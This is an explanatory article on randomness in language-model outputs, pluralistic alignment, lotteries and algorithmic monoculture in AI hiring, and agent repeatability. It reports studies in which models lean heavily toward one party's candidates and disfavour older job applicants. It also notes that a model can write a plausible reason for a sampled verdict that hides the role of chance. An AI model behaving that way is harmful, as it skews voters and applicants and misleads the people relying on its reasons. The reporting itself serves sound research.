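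The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Misaki and Akiba prove a limit on the error for this method when the number of options $M$ is prime and the characters are independent. Let $d$ be the distance between an even spread and the remainders produced by a single character, where 0 means perfectly even. If $d$ is the same for all $n$ characters, the final choice is within

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\,(2d)^n$$

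of an even spread. With seven weekdays and $d = 0.3$, this is about 0.16 for four characters and less than 0.0001 for twenty. The limit becomes useless if $d$ is one half or more, as it could be if the model nearly always writes the same string. A separate theorem covers characters that depend on one another, using a more elaborate calculation than a sum.

In tests with five models and five sets of stated odds, the method reduced the error in 24 of the 25 combinations, by 51% to 99%. The exception was a fair choice between two options, which QwQ-32B already handled well. Baldelli and colleagues found the method less reliable across their models, several of which are small. The method also makes every answer longer. Open-ended requests are harder because the model has no numbered list to apply the remainder to. Misaki and Akiba report more varied answers on NoveltyBench, but in a separate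 test with Qwen3-8B, 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 16 different shades with a random string and 18 without one.

### Training for variety

Baldelli and colleagues tried to teach 12 open models to sample directly by training them on requests for a single random number from a stated distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width. In one version, called *soft-target* training, they calculated the correct probability of every possible next token. If half the probability belongs to numbers starting with 3, for example, the model learns to begin with a 3 half the time. In the *hard-target* version, they trained the model on many numbers drawn from the right distribution.

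Both versions typically cut the sampling error to between a half and a quarter of its original size, even for kinds of distribution that the models hadn't seen in training. The improvement also carried over from numbers to words. Qwen3-14B's most common weekday fell from 80% of its answers to about 40%, which is still nearly three times an even share. The four cities that Gemma-3-27B favoured fell from 74% of its answers to 15% with soft targets and 24% with hard ones.

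The main harm was to mathematics. Averaged over the 12 models, the score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 0.494 to 0.321 with soft targets and 0.414 with hard targets. Under more lenient marking, it fell from 0.645 to 0.529 and 0.551 respectively. Scores on several other tests rose slightly. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that practising short answers without reasoning made the models worse at mathematics. If so, the harm comes from the training examples rather than from better sampling, and mixing in some worked problems might prevent it.

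More variety also helps only if the added probability goes to good answers. On NoveltyBench, the value of the answers rose for eight of the 12 models but fell for the other four. On the prompts from real users, soft targets raised GPT-OSS-20B from 4.9 distinct answers out of ten to 8.6, but the value of its answers fell from 3.6 to 2.0. After hard-target training, one of its car recommendations was a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer", which doesn't exist. When asked for an African capital, the soft-target version of Qwen3-14B once answered Lagos, which is no longer the capital of Nigeria.

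Another approach, called *mode conditioning*, trains the model to give different answers under different labels. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does this with simple instructions such as "You are role 3". During training, the model answers each request under six roles. Each answer earns a reward for quality, plus a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five. Two nearly identical answers therefore earn almost no bonus, even if the other four are very different. An answer earns the bonus only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same request, which discourages answers that are different but nonsensical.

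With this training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, up from 18. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by about ten percentage points, so here the added variety didn't reduce accuracy. When a request has one right answer, such as Einstein's birthday, the system can leave out the role and get the model's standard reply. The reward applies to the set of answers, as the earlier argument requires, but the system decides when a set is needed.

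*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested the value of variety in search using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Some solutions are easier to find by following one line of calculation to its end before trying another, and some by exploring many lines side by side. The researchers trained a separate model for each strategy and divided the attempts equally between them. The success rate on a single attempt was the same as or slightly lower than with standard training. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles chosen to be hard for one of the two strategies. A loss function that scored only single attempts would have shown no improvement, or a slight decline.

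### Could a committed model list several options?

If one user wants alternatives, the system can commit to a single reply that lists several, such as five good names for a horse, and the user can ask for more. This is usually better than sampling, because the model has its earlier suggestions in context and can avoid repeating them. A model can also vary the items within a list without much randomness at each step. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked models for lists of numbers in stated proportions. Some models, including Qwen-2.5, put almost all the probability on one number at each step. When the target proportions were nearly even, their lists still matched them about as well as lists from models that spread probability more widely.

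A list can also provide variety in a search. For example, the system can ask for ten different approaches to a proof and assign one to each attempt. Sampling is still useful when the list omits an approach that a random draw would occasionally produce.

A list doesn't stop many users from receiving the same ideas. If a thousand shops ask for a slogan and the model commits to one list of five, every shop gets the same five slogans. Models that offer several options also tend to include the obvious one. In Schaeffer and colleagues' collection of time metaphors, 132 of the 750 replies offered more than one metaphor, and their counts imply that about 60% of those replies included a river. The order of the list also matters if most people take the first item.

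The system can fix this by generating a varied list and using an ordinary random number generator to choose which item each user sees. It can also assign users to different roles by account number. Both methods spread the ideas more evenly than sampling from a collapsed distribution, which would still give most people the river.

Whether a model should vary its answers across users depends on what each user gives up. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a model asked about cars should behave like one adviser, who would recommend the same car every time, or like a group of people, who would name several. Varying the recommendation does a buyer no harm if several cars suit them equally well, but if one car is clearly better for them, a random recommendation can give them a worse car just to add variety across buyers.

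## Should answers follow the spread of human opinion?

People who disagree about politics or morals rarely think the other side's answer is just as good, whereas a car buyer may find that several cars suit them equally well. When a model answers a political or moral question for millions of people, its developer has to decide how to handle the disagreement. Researchers use the term *pluralistic alignment* for the aim of representing people's differing values instead of averaging them.

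### Three kinds of pluralism

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Some residents want a broad expansion, some want exemptions, and others want to keep current car access. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three ways for a model to handle a question like this.

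Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model adopts whatever perspective someone requests, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population $G$ would give it:

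$$P_M(y \mid x, G) = P_H(y \mid x, G)$$

Here $P_M$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_H$ is the share of people in $G$ who would give that answer.

Only distributional pluralism calls for sampling. An Overton answer can be the same text for every user, and a steered answer depends only on what the user requests. A developer might still sample when preparing an Overton answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing many answers to find out which views exist, then training the model to combine them in one reply. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to write the different perspectives itself.

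### A thousand users, one question

Suppose 70% of a city's residents hold view A on car-free streets, 20% hold B and 10% hold C. A thousand residents, split in the same proportions, each ask the model once.

If the model samples in these proportions, about 700 users get A, 200 get B and 100 get C. The answers as a whole reproduce the split, but each user's draw is unrelated to that user's own opinion. The chance that the two match is

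$$0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$$

Always giving view A matches the view of 70% of users. Giving each view as often as users hold it is probability matching, which has the same loss of accuracy as in the card-guessing game. The table shows how many users in each group would see their own view in the reply.

| What the model does | Holders of A (700) | Holders of B (200) | Holders of C (100) | Total |
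|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples one view | 490 | 40 | 10 | 540 |
| Always gives the majority view | 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Summarises all three views | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

Sampling lets 50 of the 300 people in the minority see their own view, but 210 people in the majority no longer see theirs. Of the 200 users who get the minority answer, B, 160 disagree with it. That could help if the aim is to expose people to unfamiliar ideas, but a summary does this for everyone.

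Whether users see their own opinion in a reply is also a poor measure of the reply's quality. A model could score 1,000 out of 1,000 on this measure by guessing each user's politics and agreeing with them. Steerable pluralism avoids this if the user chooses the perspective. But Sorensen and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which perspectives a model may adopt, and that broadly defined perspectives can lead to stereotypes.

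A summary has weaknesses too. It has to cover several views, so it doesn't work when the answer must be one word. Listing the views side by side can also imply that they have equal support, a problem known as *false balance*. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. If a poll exists, every user can learn more about public opinion from one sentence giving the figures of 70%, 20% and 10% than from a random draw.

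### Simulating a survey

Matching a population's spread of opinion is most clearly useful when someone wants to know what that population thinks. Social scientists use language models to try out questionnaires before paying for real respondents. If the model always gave the majority view, every simulated respondent would give the same answer, and the results would be useless for this purpose.

Even here, the researcher needs the proportions, and repeated sampling is only one way to get them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared repeated sampling with asking the model for the percentages. They used 92 questions from three surveys, on science and health, American public opinion, and moral values. Their score is based on how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's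 distribution into the human one, with 100 for a perfect match.

Averaged over the strongest model from each of five families, stated percentages scored 80.1 and sampled answers scored 64.0. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling, because each estimate came from only five draws, so shares could only be multiples of 20%. Kambhatla and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.7, which makes common answers even more common. But the result agrees with the earlier experiments in which models calculated the right odds and then gave answers that didn't match them.

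Scores in the eighties are less impressive than they sound. Suppose a question about trust in doctors has four answers, from "a lot" to "not at all". People choose them in the proportions 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, and the model predicts 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%. The model scores about 82 by this measure. Predicting 25% for every answer without reading the question would score 88.

Kambhatla and colleagues then trained a simple statistical correction on real survey results and applied it to the models' percentages. Across the study's 15 models, the correction raised the score by an average of 16.3 points and helped in 94.8% of the combinations of model, survey and method. Between one and ten real distributions could be enough to fit it. After correction, stated percentages and sampled answers scored almost the same, at about 85. However, the correction made the match worse for some demographic groups,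 and telling a model to imagine belonging to a group didn't reliably help.

Real results aren't available for every new question. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a country's opinions without them. The system takes public statistics on attributes such as age, gender and education, and uses the attributes relevant to the question to build groups. For each group, a model writes several different perspectives, since people of the same age and education still disagree. A model predicts a distribution of answers for each perspective, and the system averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

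They tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with results from 131 countries. Compared with Modular Pluralism, the method reduced the distance from the real results by 8.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model and on whether the test included all questions or only those on health and the environment. With Qwen3-14B on the full set, the distance fell from 0.337 to 0.276, where zero is a perfect match. Asking the same model directly for each country's answers gave 0.408. On questions held out from training, a version of Mistral-7B trained on actual survey results did better than the new method, with a distance of 0.217 compared with 0.292.

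A model trained on a small survey should predict the full results better than that survey does by itself. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) tested this in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, a comparison that earlier work had often left out. Across five large surveys, the small samples had an average distance of 0.135 from the full results. Qwen3-4B had a distance of 0.808 when asked directly, about six times as large. Standard training on the samples reduced this to 0.121, only slightly better than the samples alone.

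Their own method reached 0.106. It first fits the model to the sample, then trains it on how opinions shift when one background attribute changes, for example from rural to urban. Because it estimates each shift from many pairs of groups, it can improve predictions for groups with few respondents. It assumes that the attributes act independently, which won't always hold. It needed 53% to 69% less real data for the same accuracy. On this evidence, a language model is better at extending a real survey than at replacing one.

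### Changing the model's own answers

Kambhatla and colleagues' and Wu and colleagues' methods estimate public opinion without changing how a chatbot replies. A chatbot's random draws follow public opinion only if its own probabilities match it. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to match public opinion on OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls. The average distance from the real results fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen.

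Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't correct a model that ranks an unpopular answer first.

Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo also trained the model on questions from *Family Feud*, a game show that asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. For about 30% of the questions, the untrained model didn't produce any answer the respondents had given. Training reduced this to 20% on new questions, but the model lost some of its creative ability. Training a general chatbot this way could therefore make it worse at unrelated tasks.

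### Proportional answers in ordinary conversation

For ordinary conversation, the main argument for proportional answers is that they keep minority views in circulation. If a model always gives view A, people who learn about the subject mainly from the model may never come across B or C. Under sampling, 300 of the thousand users hear B or C. Some current models do lose this variety. Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that standard training after pretraining can make a model's answers match a population's less closely. In the earlier calculation with a KL penalty, a 60 to 40 split turned into odds of 58 to 1.

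The benefit in this argument is spread across all users, but each user sees only one draw. Someone who gets C can't tell that only 10% of residents hold it. A user who asks the same question twice will get two different views 46% of the time, and may reasonably conclude that the model has no basis for either.

Proportional answers are worse still for questions of fact. Wu and colleagues note that attitudes to vaccination vary even where the medical evidence is clear. If 10% of a population wrongly believes that a vaccine causes a certain disease, a model that follows opinion would tell 100 of every 1,000 users that it does. A model should report the share of people who believe this to anyone who asks about public opinion, but that share is not the probability that the belief is true.

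Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a distributional model repeats harmful views as often as people hold them. They suggest first limiting the answers to reasonable ones. If C were unacceptable, the system could remove it and rescale the other two to about 78% and 22%. But someone has to decide what is unacceptable, and the distribution no longer matches the population's.

### Whose opinions count?

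A distributional model needs a population to match, and Sorensen and colleagues ask which population is right for a general system like ChatGPT. The choice can reverse the majority. Suppose 70% of people support a policy in a country of 50 million, and 20% support it in a neighbouring country of 5 million. Support across the two countries is about 65% if every person counts equally, and 45% if each country counts equally.

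The choice also matters within a country. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, giving every demographic group the same weight predicted national opinion slightly better than weighting the groups by size. With Qwen3-14B, the distances were 0.276 and 0.284. Although larger groups contribute more to a national result, the predictions for them had larger errors, so giving them less weight improved the total. The weights that fit the data best may therefore be hard to defend as fair representation.

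A model can match the overall result but misrepresent particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model that swaps these percentages still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. If it answered on behalf of either group, it would usually give the opinion that most of the group rejects.

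### A single answer that both sides accept

A developer can also look for one answer that people on each side of a debate would consider fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls this *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. An answer with 80% approval from each side meets this standard, but one with 95% from one side and 60% from the other does not, even if favoring the larger side raises average approval.

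Equal approval turns Overton pluralism into something a developer can measure and a model can commit to. Unlike proportional representation, it gives a side with 10% of the population as much say as a side with 70%. This protects small groups, but it makes the choice of sides very important. If people who deny a well-established fact count as a side, equal approval will push the answer towards false balance.

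### What the developers' rules imply

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included two rules directly relevant to contested questions, both listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. One was to assume an objective point of view, and the other was to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The first fits Overton pluralism best, since a model can describe the main views without taking a side. The second is closer to steerable pluralism, because it lets a user request the case for a particular position. Neither rule calls for a model to take a side at random.

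OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its statement that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants or what society should choose. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The emphasis on people's own judgement again favours setting out the options or following the user's stated perspective over a random draw, which would choose for the user without giving a reason.

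Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as emphasising character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. An adviser of good character would hardly pick a political opinion at random and then argue for it, so the constitution's approach also weighs against answers that follow the spread of human opinion. But it doesn't by itself determine when a model should survey the views and when it should adopt one on request.

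Models don't always follow developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against such rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. OpenAI's models tended to do better on rules about presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Each model chose its usual party less often where local opinion strongly favoured the other, but GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts,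 and Grok still chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. OpenAI responded that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

If many voters followed such advice, each model would push elections in one direction. Sampling candidates in proportion to local support would remove most of that push, but each voter would still get a recommendation unrelated to their views. Steerable pluralism suits this request better. The model could ask which issues matter most to the voter, then name the candidate whose positions fit them best.

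## Should decisions about people include a lottery?

Employers, lenders and hospitals that use a model to score people usually give the interview, loan or treatment to those with the highest scores. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that these institutions should often draw lots instead. They reason that people who miss out can still have a claim to what others received, that predictions of who deserves a scarce good are uncertain, and that the same people may lose every time if many institutions decide in the same way.

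The argument for a lottery applies only when there isn't enough for everyone who qualifies. A lender with enough money for every qualified borrower has no reason to refuse some of them at random. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, because a court has to judge each defendant without comparing them with others.

### Broome's account of fairness

The idea of a claim comes from the philosopher John Broome. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that utilitarian reasoning can't adequately explain why a random choice sometimes seems fair. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney and would benefit equally. By the no-gain proof, tossing a coin has the same expected benefit as picking the first patient, yet many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

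Broome argues that both patients have a claim to the kidney, meaning that others owe it to them for a reason such as need, and that fairness requires treating equal claims equally. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, points out that on this theory, giving the kidney to nobody would be perfectly fair, though usually wrong for other reasons. A lottery would be the second fairest option, because it gives the patients equal chances but unequal outcomes.

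Broome thinks that when people's claims to a good differ in strength, each person's chance of getting it should be proportional to their claim. If equal claims call for equal chances, he finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this is an intuition, not an argument, and that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Spiekermann (2022) reports in *Good reasons for losers* that several other philosophers accept lotteries only to break exact ties.

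Uncertainty makes this dispute less important in practice. If a model scores two applicants at 0.71 and 0.70 but is typically wrong by 0.05, the employer can't tell which has the stronger claim. Even someone who accepts lotteries only for ties could accept one here.

### Weighted and partial lotteries

In the simplest version of the proposal, a person with claim $c_i$ wins a place with probability

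$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where the sum covers everyone still in the draw. Three applicants with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. If there are more places, the draw continues among those who remain.

This rule can produce troubling results when claims are very unequal. Suppose one kidney patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a transplant and another has a 1% chance. If survival chances measure their claims, the lottery gives the kidney to the second patient once in a hundred draws. The philosopher Brad Hooker raised an objection of this kind, calling such a result a great unfairness. It is troubling because the first patient loses almost certain survival to someone who will almost certainly die anyway. The average loss doesn't explain the problem, because a weighted lottery between patients with survival chances of 51% and 49% loses just as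 many lives on average, about one per hundred transplants, compared with always choosing the stronger candidate.

Broome's theory also allows other considerations to outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He considers a coin toss the fair procedure, but says we should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs fairness in this case.

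Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery. With 100 applicants and 20 interviews, an employer could interview the top ten applicants and draw lots among the next 20 for the other ten interviews. The remaining 70 would get none. In a simulation with places for a quarter of the candidates, a lottery of this kind lowered the expected success rate of those selected by about 2%. With three or more institutions, it cut the share of people rejected everywhere by over 20%.

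They also tested a lottery based on uncertainty in the predictions, using Swiss unemployment records. The task was to offer help to the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of a model, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter was selected automatically. The others entered a draw, with odds based on how many versions had picked them.

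With one standard type of model, this lottery decided 32% of the places, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable type, it decided 74% of the places, and accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5%. The spread in this lottery measures how far each person's place depends on which records the model happened to learn from. Jain and colleagues argue that an institution's apparent loss of accuracy may be partly an illusion, because the original ranking was more precise than the evidence justified.

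### Ten employers and one rule

Suppose ten employers receive the same 100 applications and each can interview 20 people. If they all use the same fixed ranking, the applicant in 25th place gets ten rejections. Now suppose each employer holds the partial lottery described above, with its own draw and even chances for the 20 borderline applicants. The probability that all ten reject this applicant is

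$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024},$$

or about one in a thousand. The draws have to be independent. If the employers shared one draw, the applicant would again have a 50% chance of losing everywhere.

The employers hold 200 interviews in either case. Under the fixed ranking, 20 people get ten interviews each and 80 get none. Under the lotteries, the top ten still get ten each, the next 20 average five, and about 70 people get none.

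Researchers call the use of one decision rule by many institutions *algorithmic monoculture*. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures its effect by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. Among the 20 borderline applicants, the fixed ranking rejects half everywhere, which is 512 times the share expected if each decision were an independent even chance. Hedden and Raghavan trace the main moral objection to Creel and several co-authors, including Hellman. A single employer's odd rule does limited harm because a rejected applicant can try elsewhere, but trying elsewhere doesn't help if every employer uses the same rule.

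Monoculture can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that can each use their own screening method or a more accurate shared one. Suppose the shared method overlooks a certain strong candidate 10% of the time, while each firm's own method independently overlooks the candidate 20% of the time. Both firms miss the candidate 10% of the time with the shared method, but only 4% of the time with their own. In the model, each firm can prefer the shared method whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

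This argument for lotteries is weaker than the one from fairness. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single tool combining all the firms' methods could do at least as well as the separate methods, if anyone could build it. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that outcomes can improve greatly when firms choose interviewees strategically instead of all pursuing the top scorers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in its model of such markets.

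### How uniform are real decisions?

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. In simulated applications to a wider range of jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

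The least successful applicant in the simulation still got a positive recommendation from 52 of the 495 models. The practical problem for such a person is finding employers that use those models among the places they would realistically apply.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested language models instead. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, they had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 employers used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If each employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get none. When the employers used different language models, about 20% still got no interview, so a mix of suppliers is only a partial remedy. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

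*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) asked ten newer open models to choose between two applicants for a vacancy, running each comparison 20 times at temperature 1. It counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% after they were trained as assistants. It would be about 1% if each model independently favoured either applicant with equal probability.

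Part of this rise probably reflects better judgement, since the applicants' qualifications explained more of the trained models' choices. But the models also tended to prefer younger applicants. After training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one.

An applicant whom every model chooses 45% of the time counts as excluded in this study. If ten employers each sampled one decision, all ten would reject that person only about once in 400 cases. If each employer instead ran the comparison many times and took the majority result, each would almost always reject the applicant. Sampling helps much less for someone whom the models choose only 5% of the time, because all ten employers would still reject that person about 60% of the time.

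### Would a lottery create any more jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics of monoculture confuse interviews with jobs. If the ten employers in the example each hire one person, ten people get jobs and 90 don't, whichever rule the employers use. A lottery changes who gets the jobs, and an extra interview is often worth little to someone who is never hired.

It can still matter who gets the jobs, especially over time. If two equally qualified people compete for one job each year, a fixed tie-break could leave the same person unemployed for five years. With a fresh coin toss each year, each person has a 1 in 32 chance of that. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good shared algorithm would change its rankings as people's circumstances changed, and that several different algorithms could also keep rejecting the same person. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a mixture of fixed algorithms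 to spread jobs among people, but a new lottery each year would spread them whether or not the rankings changed.

### Like cases and reasons for rejection

If two people with identical applications compete for one interview, any procedure will give them different results. A lottery at least gives them the same chance, while a fixed tie-break, such as alphabetical order, always favours the same person. The objection that a lottery treats like cases differently is much stronger where nothing is scarce. If a bank can afford both loans, approving one and refusing an identical application is unequal treatment with no benefit.

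Rejected people may also want a reason. Spiekermann argues that a good lottery provides one, because the organiser can truthfully tell the loser, "You could easily have won." Equal odds alone don't make this convincing. He imagines an official who allocates a good between two 50-year-olds by looking up the lottery numbers that once assigned them to universities. A different number would have sent the loser to another city and perhaps into a very different life, so telling them they could easily have won means little.

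A fresh draw is therefore better than a number from someone's distant past. It is also better than assigning results by account number, which might be reasonable for slogans. If many employers used the same number in the same way, they would all reject the same people. An employer that uses a fresh draw still needs to explain the score that set the odds, so that applicants can correct mistakes or improve their chances.

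### Repeated applications

Independent draws give an advantage to people who apply more often. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, when employers ranked people at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When employers shared a single model, they were about twice as likely. Hedden and Raghavan note that wealthier people can often send more applications, so a lottery could increase one kind of inequality while reducing another.

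Repeated attempts at the same employer are easier to prevent. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, an applicant would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, but the employer can allow each person one draw per vacancy and keep the result. Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days, which prevented quick retries but also meant that different employers used the same results. A lottery result should apply to only one vacancy, with a new draw for the next.

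### A deliberate lottery or sampled text?

Sampling a language model's verdict is a lottery whose odds come from the model's training and the wording of the prompt. Nobody chose those odds to match the applicants' claims. If a model writes "reject" 97% of the time for a borderline applicant, ten employers that each sample one verdict will all reject that person 74% of the time. The order of the applicants can also affect the choice. Bone and colleagues put each applicant first in half of their trials for this reason, but an employer that runs the prompt only once can't balance the order.

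A lottery with badly chosen odds can be less fair than no lottery. Hedden and Raghavan give an example in which fairness requires giving one person a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. Always choosing the first person is closer to those chances than tossing a fair coin.

Jain and colleagues similarly argue that although judges often disagree about the same case, their disagreements don't give people chances in proportion to their claims, and social bias can concentrate the bad outcomes on some groups. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, likewise sees a reason to prefer a specially designed lottery to a "natural" one that people suspect of bias.

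In a deliberate lottery, the employer first scores everyone with a tested rule and sets the odds. A random number generator then makes one draw, and the employer records it. An auditor can check whether applicants with a 50% chance won about half the time, both among older applicants and among younger ones. When the employer instead samples a verdict from a language model, there are usually no stated odds to check, and a recruiter can rerun the prompt until the preferred applicant wins. The model may also write a plausible reason for whichever verdict comes up, which hides the role of chance from the applicant.

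A well-run lottery doesn't correct a biased score. If a model underrates older applicants, a lottery weighted by its scores gives them worse odds at every employer that uses the model. Employers have to test for that bias before setting the odds.

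## What do high-stakes uses require?

A patient who gets the wrong dose may have no second chance, unlike a job applicant who loses one fair draw and can enter another. When errors are this serious, a hospital or a bank needs to know more than a system's average accuracy. It needs to know whether the system is *repeatable*, meaning that it gives the same result each time it does the same task, and whether the harm from its errors is *bounded*, meaning that even a bad error does no more harm than someone has agreed to accept. Neither property implies correctness, since a model that prescribes the same wrong dose every time is repeatable.

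### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models are both 99% accurate. The erratic one fails on a random 1% of its runs, whatever the task, while the consistent one always fails on the same 1% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest.

| | Erratic model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that a task succeeds five times running | 95% | 99% |
| Chance that a task succeeds 100 times running | 37% | 99% |
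| Error rate after a majority vote of three runs | 0.03% | 1% |

Repeated runs reduce the erratic model's errors. A majority vote over three independent runs is wrong only if at least two of them fail, which happens about three times in 10,000. If a reliable checker catches each failure, a single retry lowers the error rate to one in 10,000. Neither method helps the consistent model, because it fails the same way each time. But a developer can find its failures by testing each kind of task once, then block those tasks or send them to a person. Blocking tasks doesn't help with the erratic model, because it is equally likely to fail on any of them.

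One round of testing can't distinguish a consistent model from an erratic one if each fails about ten of 1,000 tasks. In a second round on the same tasks, the consistent model fails the same ten, while the erratic model fails a different ten or so.

The consistent model isn't always safer. If the tasks it fails come from one group of patients, that group gets the wrong result every time, which raises the fairness problem of uniform decisions. A hospital can block these tasks only if someone recognises them before the model attempts them.

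Real systems fail in both ways, and the proportions are measurable. If $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, $\bar p$ is the average over $T$ tasks, and each run either succeeds or fails, the total variance of the results splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)^2$$

The first part, variation between runs of the same task, accounts for all of the erratic model's variance, while the second, variation between tasks, accounts for all of the consistent model's. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) bases its statistics on this kind of separation. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured both parts for a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks with five runs each. Variation between runs made up about 22% of the total, so any single recorded score depended partly on which run the benchmark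 saved. Of the 24 tasks the model passed at least once, it passed only 12 in all five runs.

### How repeatable are current agents?

An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, for example by issuing a refund or editing a file. Researchers measure an agent's repeatability with *pass^k*, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the standard estimate is

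$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. More attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight of eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. Much of the failure was therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as with the consistent model. In the paper's own experiments, with 23,392 runs, reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks became longer and more complex.

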